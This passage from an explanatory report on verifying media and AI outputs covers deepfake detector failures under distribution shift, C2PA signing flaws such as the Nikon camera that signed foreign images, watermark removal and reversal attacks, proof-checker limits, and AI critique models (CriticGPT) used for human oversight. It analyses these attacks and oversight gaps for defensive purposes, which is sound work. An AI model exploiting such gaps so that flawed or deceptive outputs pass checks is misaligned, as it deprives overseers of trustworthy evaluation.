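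| FotoForensics (interpreted) | 53 of 63 | 16 of 37 | 1.9 | 2% | 66% |
| InVID & WeVerify (interpreted) | 55 of 63 | 23 of 37 | 1.4 | 1% | 58% |

InVID & WeVerify caught the largest share of fakes, but its "fake" verdicts are the weakest evidence of fakery because it also led the investigators to flag most of the genuine photographs. The two groups of tools were tested on different images, so comparisons between them are rough. The ratios are also imprecise. One more false alarm would lower FaceOnLive's from 8.4 to 7. An investigator who judged the classifiers' 150 images by eye alone, zooming in where needed, got 94% right, compared with 79% for the best classifier. Rettinger and colleagues conclude in a later conference abstract that the tools are useful for early triage but not as evidence on their own.

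The averages also don't show that all three classifiers labelled all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator, as real. They gave genuine images that label slightly less often, so a "real" label from any of them was no evidence against a HeyGen fake. Ten images is a small sample, but it is unlikely that all three tools missed every one by chance.

### When the fakes change

The HeyGen result is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the items a verifier was built or tested on and those it is now used on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of how this shift affects detectors. The team collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking site. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original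 sources and looking for signs of manipulation. The team then used it to test open-source detectors that had done extremely well on older academic collections.

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the video detectors give an average fall closer to 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a detector that starts near 100% and loses almost half its score does about as well as guessing. The AUC of AASIST, a speech detector, fell from 100% to 43%. The material was harder than average because people had submitted it when they couldn't decide for themselves, but that is also when they are most likely to want a detector.

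A detector can fail on new fakes because the trace it relies on has changed. *PulseGuard* (2026) describes a test of DeepFakesON-Phys, which looks for signs of a pulse in the face. The developers of DeepFakesON-Phys reported an AUC of 99.9% on face swaps, which partly preserve the physiological signals in the source video. The AUC was 57.6% on newer fakes that synthesise a talking face, where the signals are different.

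The DF26 collection, which fooled many human viewers, shows how severe this problem had become by 2026. Shykula and colleagues tested nine academic detectors on clips from seven recent video generators. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best reached an AUC of 69.7%, down from 89.9% on a more traditional collection. Another fell from 94.3% to 49.8%. On clips from Grok Imagine, one detector had an AUC of 13.6%, so it usually rated a genuine clip as more likely to be fake than a generated one.

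Much of this is due to old training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose to at least 93.1% on three commercial generators it had never trained on. The retraining made no real difference on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Training on a different generator left the average almost unchanged, and training on yet another lowered it. Retraining can therefore help a great deal, but developers may not be able to predict which fakes it will help detect.

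More varied training data also seems to help. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), which describes an entry in a detection competition, reports an AUC of 74.5% after training on a narrow dataset and 93.0% after training on the most varied one. Even with the most varied dataset, the AUC fell to about 70% on images that combined heavy blur, noise and compression. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues, however, that adding a few more data collections cannot solve the problem, because the range of possible recordings is unlimited and keeps changing. The DF26 results are consistent with both views, since retraining worked well on some new generators and failed on others.

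Ordinary editing can cause a shift even without a new generator. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes a 2024 test with a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. After the testers lowered the clip's resolution and cut the end, a detector labelled it "not a deepfake". Chandra and colleagues found that speech detectors missed many more fakes when the clips had background music, as fake clips often do.

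Averaging results across collections can also make a detector look better than it is. For example, genuine clips might score 0.1 and fakes 0.3 in one collection, while genuine clips score 0.6 and fakes 0.8 in another. The AUC is 100% in each, so the average is 100%. But if a newsroom receives clips like those in both collections, genuine clips of the second type will score higher than fakes of the first. The AUC for the mixture is 75% if the groups are equally large, and no single threshold separates all the genuine clips from all the fakes.

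Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) found in *When AUC Misleads* that, across seven collections, the average AUC consistently overstated performance on the combined material. Their alternative, Cross-AUC, combines the average with a measure of how far apart the scores of real and fake items are. *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, also from 2026, uses the same name for a different calculation, which compares the real items in each collection with the fakes in every other collection and averages the results. This calculation would give 50% in the example above.

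### Where commercial tools do better

Commercial detectors have often performed better on material from real use. In Chandra and colleagues' tests of versions from December 2024, the best commercial models correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped determine the labels used to score them. When labellers could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

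Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found a larger advantage for commercial tools on images. They collected 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, mostly in the United States, and ran commercial tools on them in September 2025. Four tools reached AUCs between 94% and 96% on the images, compared with 75% for the best academic detector. Paying for a tool did not guarantee good results. Several companies claimed more than 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the tools they tested were right less than 65% of the time.

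Even among the good tools, the choice depends on which error matters more. Reality Defender had the highest accuracy on the images, at 93.5%, compared with 83.6% for Hive Moderation. The published rates imply that Reality Defender missed 11 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 genuine images, while Hive missed 37 fakes and wrongly flagged only 1 genuine image. A "fake" verdict from Hive is therefore stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 26, against 8 for Reality Defender. Reality Defender's accuracy is higher because 86% of the test images were fake. With so few genuine images, though, the comparison between the two ratios is very uncertain.

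On video, all three commercial tools were less accurate than a rule that calls everything fake. Hive had the best AUC, 78%, but at its normal threshold it labelled 66% of the fakes as genuine. A lower threshold would probably have helped, but Lin and colleagues point out that users rarely have the videos already known to be real or fake that they would need to choose one, and that a threshold that works well may stop working as fakes change.

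Commercial detectors may do better mostly because they are trained on newer and more varied data. When Chandra and colleagues trained open-source models on part of their 2024 material, the best reached 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, only about three points behind the commercial tools. Deshmukh and colleagues also found that commercial tools had the best typical performance, although some free detectors matched or beat the best general-purpose AI models. Shykula and colleagues did not test commercial tools, so the low scores on DF26 may not apply to those tools.

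### The paradox of the trusted detector

In Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic figure for proprietary detectors, the company's own kind. They suggest that these could be about 95% accurate on images and video from known generators, if nobody has altered the files to fool them. They call this speculation based on Microsoft's analyses to date. An editor often cannot tell whether a file meets either condition. In published attacks they cite, detectors often caught fewer than 70% of fakes and sometimes fewer than 30%. Defences can help. In Microsoft's own experiments, attackers without access to a detector's inner workings succeeded 41% of the time at first, but only 2% after the researchers trained the detector on such attacks.

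Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people believe a detector more as it performs better, so its remaining failures may be "the most trusted and, therefore, the most devastating". They worry mainly about fakes that pass as genuine. If they are right, improving a detector might do harm.

A better detector would probably lead to more successful deceptions only in unusual circumstances. Suppose that an older detector passes 300 of 1,000 fakes and a better one passes 50. If people believe the older detector's "genuine" verdicts half the time and the better one's every time, successful deceptions fall from 150 to 50. Each missed fake is more likely to be believed, but far fewer are missed. Deceptions would increase only if people had believed the older detector less than one time in six.

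The paradox is more persuasive if people stop doing other checks. If a newsroom using the older detector also searched for the original of every clip, and the search caught nine in ten of the fakes the detector missed, only 30 of the 1,000 would get through. If the editors then switched to the new detector and dropped the search because the detector was so good, 50 would get through, so the newsroom would publish more fakes with the better tool. If they kept the search and it still caught nine in ten of the missed fakes, only about 5 would get through.

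Which fakes get through also matters. A detector could halve its misses by catching more harmless memes while still passing the forged speech that starts a panic. *DeepfakeImpact* proposes weighting each error by its likely social harm, so that a better average could not hide such a failure. A determined producer can also keep altering a fake until the detector passes it, and the average miss rate then no longer applies to the fakes the newsroom receives.

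A verdict alone makes these problems worse. A "genuine" verdict from the detector that is right on 95% of both kinds is wrong about once in 1,900 times when 1 item in 100 is fake, and once in 20 times when half are, but the label looks the same in both cases. Showing the score may not solve this, because Rettinger and colleagues found that confidence scores can stay high on fakes that a tool has missed. A high score for "real" on a HeyGen portrait would mislead an editor more than the plain label. The tool's error rates on similar material, or a warning that nobody has tested it on any, would help her more.

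So the paradox is a reason to keep other checks and not to present a pass as proof, but rarely a reason to prefer a worse detector. Young and colleagues want detectors to improve, and recommend them as an extra line of defence behind signed provenance, for use by forensic experts who know how the tools fail.

They also advise against showing confidence scores to outside users, even trusted partners, because an attacker can use the scores to learn which changes bring a fake closer to passing. Published error rates for each type of fake would reveal less to attackers than a score for every upload, and would help an honest editor more. The published rates would still help forgers choose a generator, but a forger could have discovered the HeyGen gap by uploading ten pictures to a free website.

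## Signed records, watermarks and proof checkers

A signature validator checks the signed record that came with a photograph, and a proof checker checks each line of a formal proof. Unlike detectors, such verifiers do not judge the content, so their results do not depend on whether the picture looks real or the theorem sounds plausible. These results can be far more certain than a detector's score, but each settles a narrow question that people easily mistake for a broader one.

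### How a signed record works

The leading standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its signed records go by the public name of Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to produce them in October 2023. When a press photographer takes a picture with such a camera, the process runs roughly like this:

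1. The camera writes down statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. C2PA calls these *assertions*.
2. It computes a *hash* of the file. This is a short string of digits that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed even one of the bytes that went into it.
3. It puts the assertions and the hash into a record and signs the record with a secret key. The signed record is the *manifest*, and it usually travels inside the file.
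4. It attaches a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key.
5. The picture editor's validator checks the signature and looks for the authority on a *trust list* of approved ones. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If someone brightens the picture after signing, its hash no longer matches the manifest. A forger could write the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would then fail because it covers the old hash. The forger could also sign a new manifest with another key, but the validator would then show a different signer or warn that no approved authority vouches for the key. The result is therefore only as reliable as the trust list, which held just 26 certificates when the blogger Goedecke looked at it.

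A valid result proves that the protected parts of the file have not changed since someone signed it with this key. The standard lets a signer leave some parts unprotected, for example so that a photographer can later delete the location. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS position in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false position without detecting the change.

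A valid result does not prove that the statements in the manifest are true, or that the picture shows what it seems to show. C2PA's security guidance gives the example of a photograph of a television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but the viewer mistakes it for a picture of a real event. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen.

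A columnist in heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* thinks that critics exaggerate the problem, because viewers can also consider who took the picture and where. A photograph of the US president has little credibility if a stranger took it in a German village, and much more if a well-known agency photographer took it outside the White House. That seems right, but it means that the editor has to trust the photographer, whom she can reliably identify from the signature. A signed photograph is closer to testimony than a detector's label is, since the photographer saw the scene.

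### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure feature could merge a picture from another source with a new exposure and sign the result as the camera's own. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He bypassed the cryptography without having to break it, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

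An editor could have learned little about this risk from an average error rate, because nearly all the images the camera signed were presumably authentic until someone discovered the fault. After that, anyone who owned the camera and knew the method could produce as many false accepts as they liked.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. It also told users that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin, so honest photographers lost their evidence too. The forged pictures still passed validation because the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*. Horshack's images failed when he forced the check. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that one approved validator, Adobe Inspect, still showed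 the signature on such an image as valid. Another approved tool showed it as invalid, but neither tool indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The lax checking was partly deliberate. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is viewing. C2PA also relies on timestamps. Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* explains that a timestamp can show that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the authority later revoked it. If a thief steals a key in March, pictures signed in February remain trustworthy. Timestamps do not help with the Nikon fault, which was there from the day the feature launched. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker could replace a timestamp without the validator detecting the change.

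Validation can also wrongly reject a file. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. This is a serious defect for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

C2PA was already setting up a conformance programme to approve products when the Nikon fault came to light. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), companies in the first phase would vouch for their own compliance because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. The programme has since introduced two levels of security, and the signing certificate records which one a product has reached. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to meet the higher level. On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze its interim trust list, which now serves only older certificates.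 The official list has stricter rules for certificate authorities.

These changes make it easier to tell a well-protected camera from a poorly protected one, but they may not catch another fault like Nikon's. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants submit diagrams and a description of their security design, but Golaszewski and colleagues say that nobody examines the product's source code or behavior. Horshack found the Nikon fault by experimenting on a real camera. The heise columnist suggests that manufacturers should test one another's firmware before release, which would be closer to Horshack's approach.

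Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that journalists and courts should not yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes decisions. Goedecke considers it fairly robust apart from physical attacks on cameras. Both accept the cryptography but disagree about the devices, lists and software around it, and the Nikon case supports the critics on this point. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the critics' proposals in January 2026, but version 2.4, published in April, adopted none.

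### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest is data attached to the image file, so a screenshot removes it, as do most uploads to social media. Watermarks and fingerprints can survive such handling because they depend on the picture itself.

A program adds an invisible watermark to a picture by changing the pixels slightly so that they carry a hidden message, such as an identification number. A matching decoder reads the message back. Compression and cropping damage some of the message, so the decoder has to accept an imperfect match, and someone has to set the threshold. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used a watermark of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and counted it as present if at least three quarters of them (192 bits) matched. A picture without the watermark should match about half the bits by chance.

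If the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behaved like coin tosses, fewer than one such picture in a trillion would reach 192 matches, though real pictures may not fit that assumption. With a threshold of 60%, the watermark would survive more damage, but about 1 unmarked picture in 1,400 would pass by chance. Statistical detectors face the same trade-off between false accepts and false rejects, but a watermark reader does better because it looks for a signal that someone added on purpose.

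Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can use AI tools to remove a broad class of watermarks, and demonstrations that attackers can transfer some watermarks from one image to another. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine, especially since many generators never add one. In a survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

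To fingerprint a picture, a program computes a *soft hash* from a simplified, low-resolution version and stores it in a database, leaving the picture itself unchanged. The soft hash is meant to stay the same when someone compresses or slightly crops the picture, whereas C2PA's ordinary hash changes completely if one byte changes. Companies use this method to find copies of known child abuse images and copyrighted videos. It can only find copies of originals whose hashes are in the database. Two different pictures can also have the same soft hash, and a small edit that changes the meaning, such as a new word on a placard, may not change the hash. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

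A watermark can reveal that an image came from AI when its signed record omits this. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with AI, watermarked them, and attached signed manifests that described only an edit in a photo program. The signatures were valid because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an image came from AI. A check that flagged any image that had an AI watermark but no mention of AI in its manifest classified all 3,500 test files correctly. These included compressed, cropped and screenshot-like versions, but nobody had tried to remove the watermark. The team also signed the manifests with certificates it had made itself, which a strict validator would reject as unknown. The experiment therefore shows what a trusted signer could leave out, but an outsider would still have to get a validator to accept their certificate.

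### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues at Microsoft worked out what a validator should conclude when it can use all three methods. They assumed that an AI company had created and signed the file in a secure data centre, and that its databases linked every watermark and fingerprint to the stored manifest. They then listed the combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce, such as a missing manifest, a readable watermark and an unavailable fingerprint database. Of the 60 combinations they found, 20 justify high confidence.

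| What the validator finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| Anything else | 40 | Low or none |

Both routes to high confidence require the file to match a hash in a signed manifest exactly. In the watermark route, the watermark only helps the validator find the right manifest. A picture can therefore still get high confidence if a website removed its manifest but didn't change the picture itself. If the website also compressed the picture, the hash no longer matches and confidence drops to low, even if the watermark is still readable. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence.

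The count of 20 out of 60 that The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering is a count of possible situations, so it doesn't measure how often files get a high-confidence result. If almost every file arrived with its manifest intact, almost every file would get one. But Young and colleagues expect most files to have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match until more people adopt the system.

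A "high confidence" result means only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the truth of those statements only when Microsoft made and signed the media online. Their procedure doesn't require a validator that finds a valid manifest to look for a watermark. If a trusted signer didn't disclose the use of AI, as in Nemecek's experiment, the image would therefore get a high-confidence result, even though comparing the manifest with the watermark would have revealed the omission. That comparison seems worth adding for signers outside the validator's control.

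### True labels that mislead

In a *reversal attack*, someone makes a genuine picture look synthetic, or a synthetic one look genuine. Making a genuine picture look synthetic requires no forgery. In the version Young and colleagues describe, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. A website then reads the record, or only the watermark, and labels the photograph as AI-generated.

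Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* illustrates this with a sports photograph in which 80% of the crowd is cheering for the home team. Supporters of the away team claim the crowd is fake. One of them uses AI to alter a single person in the corner, and the validator's label then seems to confirm the claim. Viewers end up believing something false about the rest of the picture, even though the signature is valid and the record is accurate.

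Young and colleagues suggest that validators show where the edit was, along with a small copy of the original, so that viewers could see that the crowd had not changed. This works only if platforms pass on the details. In the examples they collected, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a general AI label after the uploader chose to add one.

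Making a synthetic picture look genuine is harder, because the attacker needs a signature from a trusted source. The attacker can remove the original manifest and watermark, then sign the picture again with a key stolen from someone's device. A validator can reject the result if someone has reported the theft and the validator checks for revoked certificates, but the Nikon case shows that some validators did not check.

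Because weak signals are easy to misread, Young and colleagues advise providers of public tools to consider showing only high-confidence results. Forensic investigators could still see the rest. But a compressed copy of a genuine signed photograph would then show no result, just like an unsigned one. As credentials become common, viewers may also come to suspect anything without them. Young and colleagues raise this objection and mention people who film human rights abuses without access to the right equipment.

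The likelihood ratio helps show when it is reasonable to suspect a video because it lacks credentials. Suppose that 2% of genuine news videos have valid credentials and no fakes do. The absence of credentials then has a ratio of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of genuine videos had credentials, the ratio would be 1 / 0.1, or 10. That is slightly stronger evidence than a "fake" label from the best free classifier in the test by Rettinger and colleagues. But the 90% would be an average over all sources. Hardly anyone filming a massacre on an old phone would have credentials, so their absence from such footage would still be almost no evidence of fakery. Viewers who apply the ratio of 10 to this footage will disbelieve genuine witnesses.

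*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) correctly states that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved. Young and colleagues suggest that validators might eventually display a message that provenance "cannot be asserted". That would probably be better than showing nothing, which can lead viewers to supply their own explanation. The researchers also call for studies of how people react to a mix of media with and without credentials, so it is too early to assume that viewers would read the message as neutral.

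### Laws and deployments in late 2026

Governments have begun to require marking, mostly of AI output. China obliges providers to label AI-generated content and forbids people to remove the labels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to tell users when realistic images, video or voices come from AI. Young and colleagues list August 2026 as the start date for duties under two other laws:

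- The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Fines can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated media and to offer the public a tool that detects it. Large platforms must start looking for provenance data and showing it to users in January 2027, and manufacturers of new cameras must offer it as an option from 2028.

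California also requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. Young and colleagues object that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. They also worry that platforms may meet their duty by displaying ordinary, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. And a forger who runs an open-source generator at home can leave the marking out. These laws will probably do more to identify the output of cooperative companies than to expose determined forgers.

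Deployments increasingly aim to show that something is genuine. In October 2026, the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its material. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* promises that people can check that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way". This promises too much, because a validator can detect a change but cannot judge whether it misleads. On 2 December, Sony launched a service that lets photographers share verification results as web pages (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). The service covers only still images.

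### Proof checkers

Unlike a signature, which lets people rely on a producer they already trust, a formal proof lets them accept a result from a producer they do not trust. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a buggy search program.

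Readers therefore don't need to understand the software that found the proof or know how reliable it has been. They do need to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. Other programmers can write independent kernels to check the same proof. Readers should also check that the proof has no gaps and relies on no unusual assumptions, and Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, just as a photograph without credentials may still be genuine.

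The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", then x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1 is a solution, and an AI system could produce a flawless formal disproof of the misstated theorem. Lean's conventions can also surprise people, since in its standard mathematics dividing a number by zero gives zero.

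The same problem affects proofs about software. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Experts still have work to do after a computer has checked a proof. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. A checker can establish that such a proof fits the definitions it is given, but a person has to judge whether those definitions, including what counts as a quantum field theory, are the right ones. Reading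 the definitions takes an expert, but it is much less work than following the whole proof. A layperson who accepts the result relies on the software to check the proof and on experts like the committee to check the definitions.

The committee also wrote that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it builds on, a problem no proof checker could have detected (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The proof covers the existence of the theory, but the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Someone who heard only that a computer had verified "the Yang–Mills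 proof" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved the whole problem.

Proof checkers are useless when nobody can write down precisely what a correct output would be. For example, there is no formal statement to prove when the question is whether a scene in a video took place, or whether a summary is fair to the original article.

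## Critiques that give a person something to check

A critique can help people judge an output they could not have judged alone. Finding a flaw may take hours or require knowledge the reader lacks, but the reader may need only a minute to confirm it once a critique points it out. For example, a reader who is shown the relevant line can confirm that a summary has the wrong date, even though nobody can write a formal definition of a fair summary.

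### Short evidence for a hard claim

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. For some problems, solutions are hard to find but easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers each have a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method can answer every question in NP.

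Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, apply the idea to the supervision of AI. They treat the person as a computer with limited time and the model as one with unlimited time. If the model learns by copying people, it can only learn to solve problems that people can solve. If people judge its answers instead, it can also learn to solve problems whose solutions they can check. Critiques extend this further, because the person only has to judge the critiques. A good answer is then one that survives all of them:

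there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, a person who checks C finds it invalid

One of their test problems shows how little a person may need to check. A model gives the sum of 505,579 and 900,050 as 1,505,629, and the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A reader can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 and checking that nothing carries over from the columns to the right.

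A short witness can prove that an answer has a flaw, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has none. People can therefore catch a critic's false rejects by checking its complaints, but they can't catch its false accepts this way, because a critic that finds nothing wrong gives them nothing to check.

Three examples show how far the analogy holds. The first is a bug with a failing input. McAleese and colleagues describe a program that should open only files inside a folder called /safedir. It checks that the file's path starts with "/safedir", and CriticGPT's comment was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. Even a reader who cannot program can confirm this from the path /safedir-private/passwords.txt, which starts with "/safedir" but is outside that folder. As with a formal proof, it does not matter who or what produced the example.

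A false citation is nearly as easy to confirm if the critique quotes the source. Suppose an AI answer cites page 12 of a report for a cost of $4 million, and the critique quotes that page as giving $40 million. The reader can open the report and check. It is harder to confirm that a claim is missing from a source. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary stated that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and the critique was that this claim did not appear in the article. A reader can check every mention of the ship in a news article, but that could take a day with a long book.

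A critique can point to evidence of some omissions too. Another summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom and left out that it was a video game, although the passage mentioned "Minecraft Steve". Suppose, though, a summary of a 300-page safety review reports every main finding correctly and leaves out a dozen scattered qualifications, each minor. A critique can list them, and the reader can confirm that they are in the review. But to decide whether the summary is misleading without them, the reader has to know how much they matter beside everything else, which means reading most of the review.

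Checking an output is often easier than producing it, but not always. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may raise difficult economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues also ran the early OpenAI experiment in which unaided evaluators found 27% of the planted flaws. They trained language models on human-written critiques. Contractors then read summaries of some aspect of a text and listed every flaw they could find. Half worked alone, and the others saw eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt or edit. Some summaries came from the model, some were ordinary ones written by people, and some were written by people to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to spot.

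Contractors who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and found 45% of the planted ones, in about the same time. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Contractors with help could have listed more flaws because they accepted bad critiques, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each critique of them was valid. They approved 71% of the critiques from contractors with help and 73% from those without. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, so the contractors did find more real flaws. However, the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the contractors still missed more than half of the planted ones.

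Finding more flaws does not guarantee a better verdict. In an earlier trial, the team asked participants to choose the better of two answers. Critiques written by people made their choices more accurate, but critiques written by models improved accuracy only slightly, and that could have been due to chance.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code instead of summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To avoid obvious bugs, they were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT. A second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already caught.

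Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs and 63% of the time on the natural bugs. The 63% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary errors, because most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs. It may still be unrepresentative, since the natural set included only bugs that a person had found.

A version of CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that was supposedly "flawless." When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first. About three in four of its critiques did not lead to a substantially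 lower rating.

CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trifles much more often than people did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 versions of each critique and kept the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

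A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques and more false alarms.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did not beat the model on thoroughness. Evaluators preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. But McAleese and colleagues report that the teams achieved a better trade-off than the model alone, because the contractors removed some of the invented bugs and nitpicks.

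Whether people improve on CriticGPT's results can depend on how much false alarms matter. Suppose CriticGPT alone catches 70 of 100 bugs and raises 30 false alarms, while a human-machine team also catches 70 but raises only 15. Someone who cares only about missed bugs can say that the people added nothing, while someone who has to investigate every false alarm would see an improvement. A smaller length bonus could bring CriticGPT down to 15 false alarms, but it might then catch only 55 bugs. These numbers are invented, but McAleese and colleagues found this pattern with natural bugs, where no setting of the model matched the human-machine teams on both measures. They do not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms is best for training.

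Critiques from an early critic also did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct. The researchers suspect that the critic could not find the bugs, because they had generated many solutions to get a correct one but only one critique of each. The contractors also could not run the code, so even if a critique had correctly identified an input that made a solution fail, checking it would have taken much longer.

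### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

A model can be better at scoring answers than at explaining what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might recognise a contractor's writing style in a summary and give it a low score because that contractor's work often contains mistakes. Such scores could be accurate on average, but they would not help a reader find a mistake in a particular summary.

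The researchers measured the gap by generating two answers to a question and comparing two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used a critique of each answer, which a person judged for validity and severity. If the scores pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it does not explain.

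The scores did better than the critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and a reading test. As models grew, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. In a related test with pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the model's direct score identified the honest one more often than its best critiques did, no matter how many critiques it generated.

McAleese and colleagues found cases of the opposite kind when they trained classifiers to recognise code with an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The size and even the direction of the gap therefore seem to depend on the task and on each model's training.

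Where the score is more accurate than the critique, people have to choose between accuracy and a verdict they can check. One solution is to use the score to decide which answers to examine carefully, but not to reject an answer on the score alone.

### Critiques of critiques

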